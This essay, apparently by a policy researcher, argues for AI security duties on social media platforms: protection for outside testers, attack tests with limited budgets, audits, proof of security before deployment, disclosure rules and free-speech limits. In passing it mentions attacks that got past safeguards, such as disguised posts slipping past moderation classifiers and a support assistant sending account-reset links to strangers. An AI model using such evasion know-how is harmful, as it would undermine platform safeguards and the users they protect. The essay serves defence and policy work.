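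*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main hacking law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

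A law could protect testers who use only their own test accounts and posts, keep no personal data about others, report what they find, and wait 90 days before publishing. They should register with the regulator instead of the platform, because a platform that knew which accounts were tests might treat them differently. The platform would have to answer a report within 30 days. Zhang and colleagues never got an answer to their report about Grok.

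Protection alone would not let outsiders measure the effect of a fake like, because the platform holds the necessary data. Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying ranking systems are the ones companies already use internally. They proposed using these methods for public-interest studies coordinated by an independent regulatory body. They also wanted companies to involve engineers in the discussions, since they had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff. Their interest was in whether feeds lead people towards extremism, but the same kind of access could show whether coordinated blocks reduce an author's reach.

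### What an auditor would check

In *Comments in Response to Call for Consultation and Evidence on Social Media*, Nagy (2024) called for stronger audits of platforms' AI systems. He wrote the comments for the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, after false claims on social media helped fuel riots in Britain.

China already requires periodic checks of recommendation algorithms, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). The EU requires annual audits of very large platforms. The value of these checks and audits depends on what the auditor has to look for.

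An audit rule aimed at security could require the auditor to repeat the attack tests on the models in service, because the version a company submits for testing may differ from the one it deploys. The auditor would publish how often the attacks succeeded, and the regulator would approve the auditor even if the platform paid. techUK said in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a specification for assessing compliance with its AI security standard. The standard itself sets few pass marks, so an assessor could confirm that a company had tested its classifier but could not judge whether the classifier was good enough.

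### Showing security before deployment

The most demanding of the six duties would bar a platform from deploying a system until it had shown that the system was secure enough. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule for the most powerful AI models. Developers would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has asked companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control, but his request does not require them to prove that they can control those risks.

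*Tournesol* (2021), by Lê Nguyên Hoang and co-authors, gives a reason to apply the idea to ranking systems too. It describes a project that collects people's judgements about which videos platforms should recommend. It argues that many trained algorithms "should be considered extremely unsafe" and that a safe model needs safe training data. If this is right, it would make sense to presume a ranking system inadequate until its developer shows otherwise.

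Under EU product law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard does not have to prove from scratch that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the AI Act's use of this "presumption of conformity via standards". ETSI's AI security standard lets a company choose its safeguards according to its own risk tolerance, so lawmakers would need to add minimum thresholds before the EU recognised it.

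A workable version could require the platform to file its attack-test results, a list of the account changes each model can trigger, and evidence that every authorisation check works. The regulator would have 30 days to object. Platforms retrain ranking systems constantly, so they should have to file again only for a new function or a substantially different model. Automated tests would have to cover the updates in between.

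*First, Do No Harm* (2023) suggests legal liability instead. Developers would face claims and penalties if they caused preventable harm by failing to manage risks before release or to monitor a product afterwards. Companies would not have to wait for a regulator, and they could use their knowledge of their own systems to decide which safeguards to buy. Liability suits cases of stolen accounts, because the victims know what they lost, but it suits manipulated feeds poorly, because a voter whose feed contained artificially promoted videos could hardly prove a loss.

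### The six duties and four kinds of failure

The author reached the verdicts in this table by reasoning, not from any study, and assumed that each duty was in force before the failure and that the company complied.

| Duty | Coordinated blocks on Twitter | Fake engagement on TikTok in Romania | Disguised posts in the moderation studies | Stolen Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests with a budget | Limited | Limited | Limited | Probably prevented |
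| Authorisation checks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented |
| Public reporting | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Mostly revealed |
| Outside testers | Revealed | Revealed, perhaps limited | Revealed | Possibly limited |
| Independent audits | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Probably too late |
| Proof before deployment | Limited | Limited | Limited | Probably prevented |

An attack test would have helped against coordinated blocks only if the testers had thought to include them. Twitter could then have made the attack harder for anyone using fake accounts, but it could not have stopped real people from coordinating.

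TikTok's case is the best evidence about audits, because the EU's audit duty already applied to the company in 2024 and did not prevent the fake comments. A test with purchased engagement might have led TikTok to improve its routine detection, since the company could recognise some fake activity once researchers reported it. The "perhaps limited" for outside testers is there because TikTok removed most of the accounts that Democracy Reporting International flagged but later found a far larger network.

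A required success rate against disguised posts would probably lead companies to fix weaknesses to simple tricks such as inverting colours. It would do less against a language model that keeps rewriting a post, and an attacker with more money than the testers could still get posts through.

The Instagram verdicts are the most certain because one request with the wrong email address could have exposed the flaw. But Meta blames a separate code path, so the tool would have passed any test that missed that path. Requiring proof before deployment has the same weakness, since a document describing the intended check would have looked convincing. An annual audit would probably have come too late because the assistant became available to all accounts in March and the breach began in April.

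Telegram users were also discussing the weakness in March. A tester who found it then and got a quick response from Meta could have prevented most of the thefts. Public reporting would have added less, since US breach laws already forced Meta to disclose how many people were affected, though it might have produced a better explanation of the cause.

### Asking for the impossible

Companies could object that no model is perfectly robust, and the impossibility argument and the long record of broken defences support this objection. It is a good objection to a literal reading of ETSI's requirement that systems withstand attacks. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that some extra risk will remain in AI systems despite the safeguards.

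This objection is weak against a test that limits the attacker's time and money, because a classifier that fails against an attacker with a month and a million euros can still stop one with an afternoon and ten euros. It is even weaker against authorisation checks, which don't require the model to resist attacks.

Companies will prepare for the official test, and defences that stop known attacks often fail when attackers adapt, so testers have to design new attacks for each system instead of running a fixed list. The regulator also has to revise the budget, because language models are making it cheaper to search for weaknesses. An attack that was over budget last year may now cost a tenth as much, and a classifier that passed then may fail against it.

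### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing a weakness can reveal it to thousands of people who would not have found it themselves. In ordinary software, researchers usually deal with this by giving the company time to release a fix before they publish. That works less well for models, because the company may still have no complete fix after 90 days.

Nagy considers full disclosure unrealistic and recommends that platforms disclose only part of how their algorithms and moderation work. A report on an attack could give its type, its success rate and the harm it can cause, but leave out the altered images or exact wording used. Users and regulators can act on that information, but an attacker would still have to work out the images or wording.

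Keeping a weakness secret does not stop attackers who already know about it, such as the Telegram users who discussed the Instagram method. But publicizing it can temporarily increase the danger, so a reporting rule should let a company delay publication until it has shut down a dangerous function.

### Small platforms and paperwork

Suppose a full programme of tests and audits costs $500,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a platform that earns $5 million and 0.0005% for one that earns $100 billion. A rule that applied equally to both could protect large companies from competition.

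Lawmakers can exempt small platforms from the expensive duties, as the EU does with its audits. Small platforms that buy moderation from the same supplier could rely on a single test of that supplier's classifier. The UK government wrote a guide to its code with small and medium-sized companies in mind, but a guide does more to reduce the cost of understanding the rules than the cost of an attack test. Small platforms need no exemption from authorisation checks, because even a small forum can compare two email addresses.

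Exemptions also have a drawback, because spammers can move to platforms that do less testing. Nagy suggests introducing models and compliance audits gradually, so that companies do not leave the market. That would give small platforms time to prepare without exempting them permanently.

Audits may well turn into paperwork, because the platform is the auditor's paying customer and a long report is easier to produce than a hard test. ETSI (2026) called traditional audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing, and introduced a specification for automated, continuous assessment. Continuous assessment would catch a model that becomes weaker after retraining, but not if the automated tests measured the wrong thing, such as whether someone had completed a risk form. Measuring how often attacks succeed is harder to turn into a formality, provided that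 the auditor designs the attacks.

### Ranking, moderation and free speech

A duty to catch more prohibited posts can silence people who broke no rule. In the earlier moderation example, a lower threshold caught more prohibited posts but wrongly flagged millions more harmless ones. This risk is the main reason to limit both missed posts and wrongful flags. Even then, a government that decides which posts are prohibited can use a security rule to control speech.

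In the United States, the First Amendment also protects some of the choices platforms make about other people's posts. The Supreme Court's July 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to compile a feed, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

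A US law that told X how much weight to give a block could run into this problem, particularly if its purpose was to make certain opinions more visible. The majority left open whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to content standards. X comes close to this when it ranks posts by predicted engagement, but it also removes posts that break its rules, so it is uncertain how a court would treat it.

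Rules against fake accounts, whatever the accounts promote, should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than rules about particular opinions. They could still fail in court, because the amendment also protects anonymous speech and a platform could argue that deciding whose likes to count is part of editing its feed. Requiring platforms to measure and report the effect of purchased engagement would interfere less with that editing than requiring them to change the ranking.

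Courts can block reporting rules too. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found this requirement likely unconstitutional because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. A count of stolen accounts or a classifier's failure rate is more factual, so a law requiring it would probably have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, although a failure rate for "hate speech" would again raise the question of how to define the term.

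Requiring authorisation checks largely avoids the speech problem. A law that stops a support assistant from sending a reset link to a stranger does not affect which posts a platform may publish, remove or recommend.
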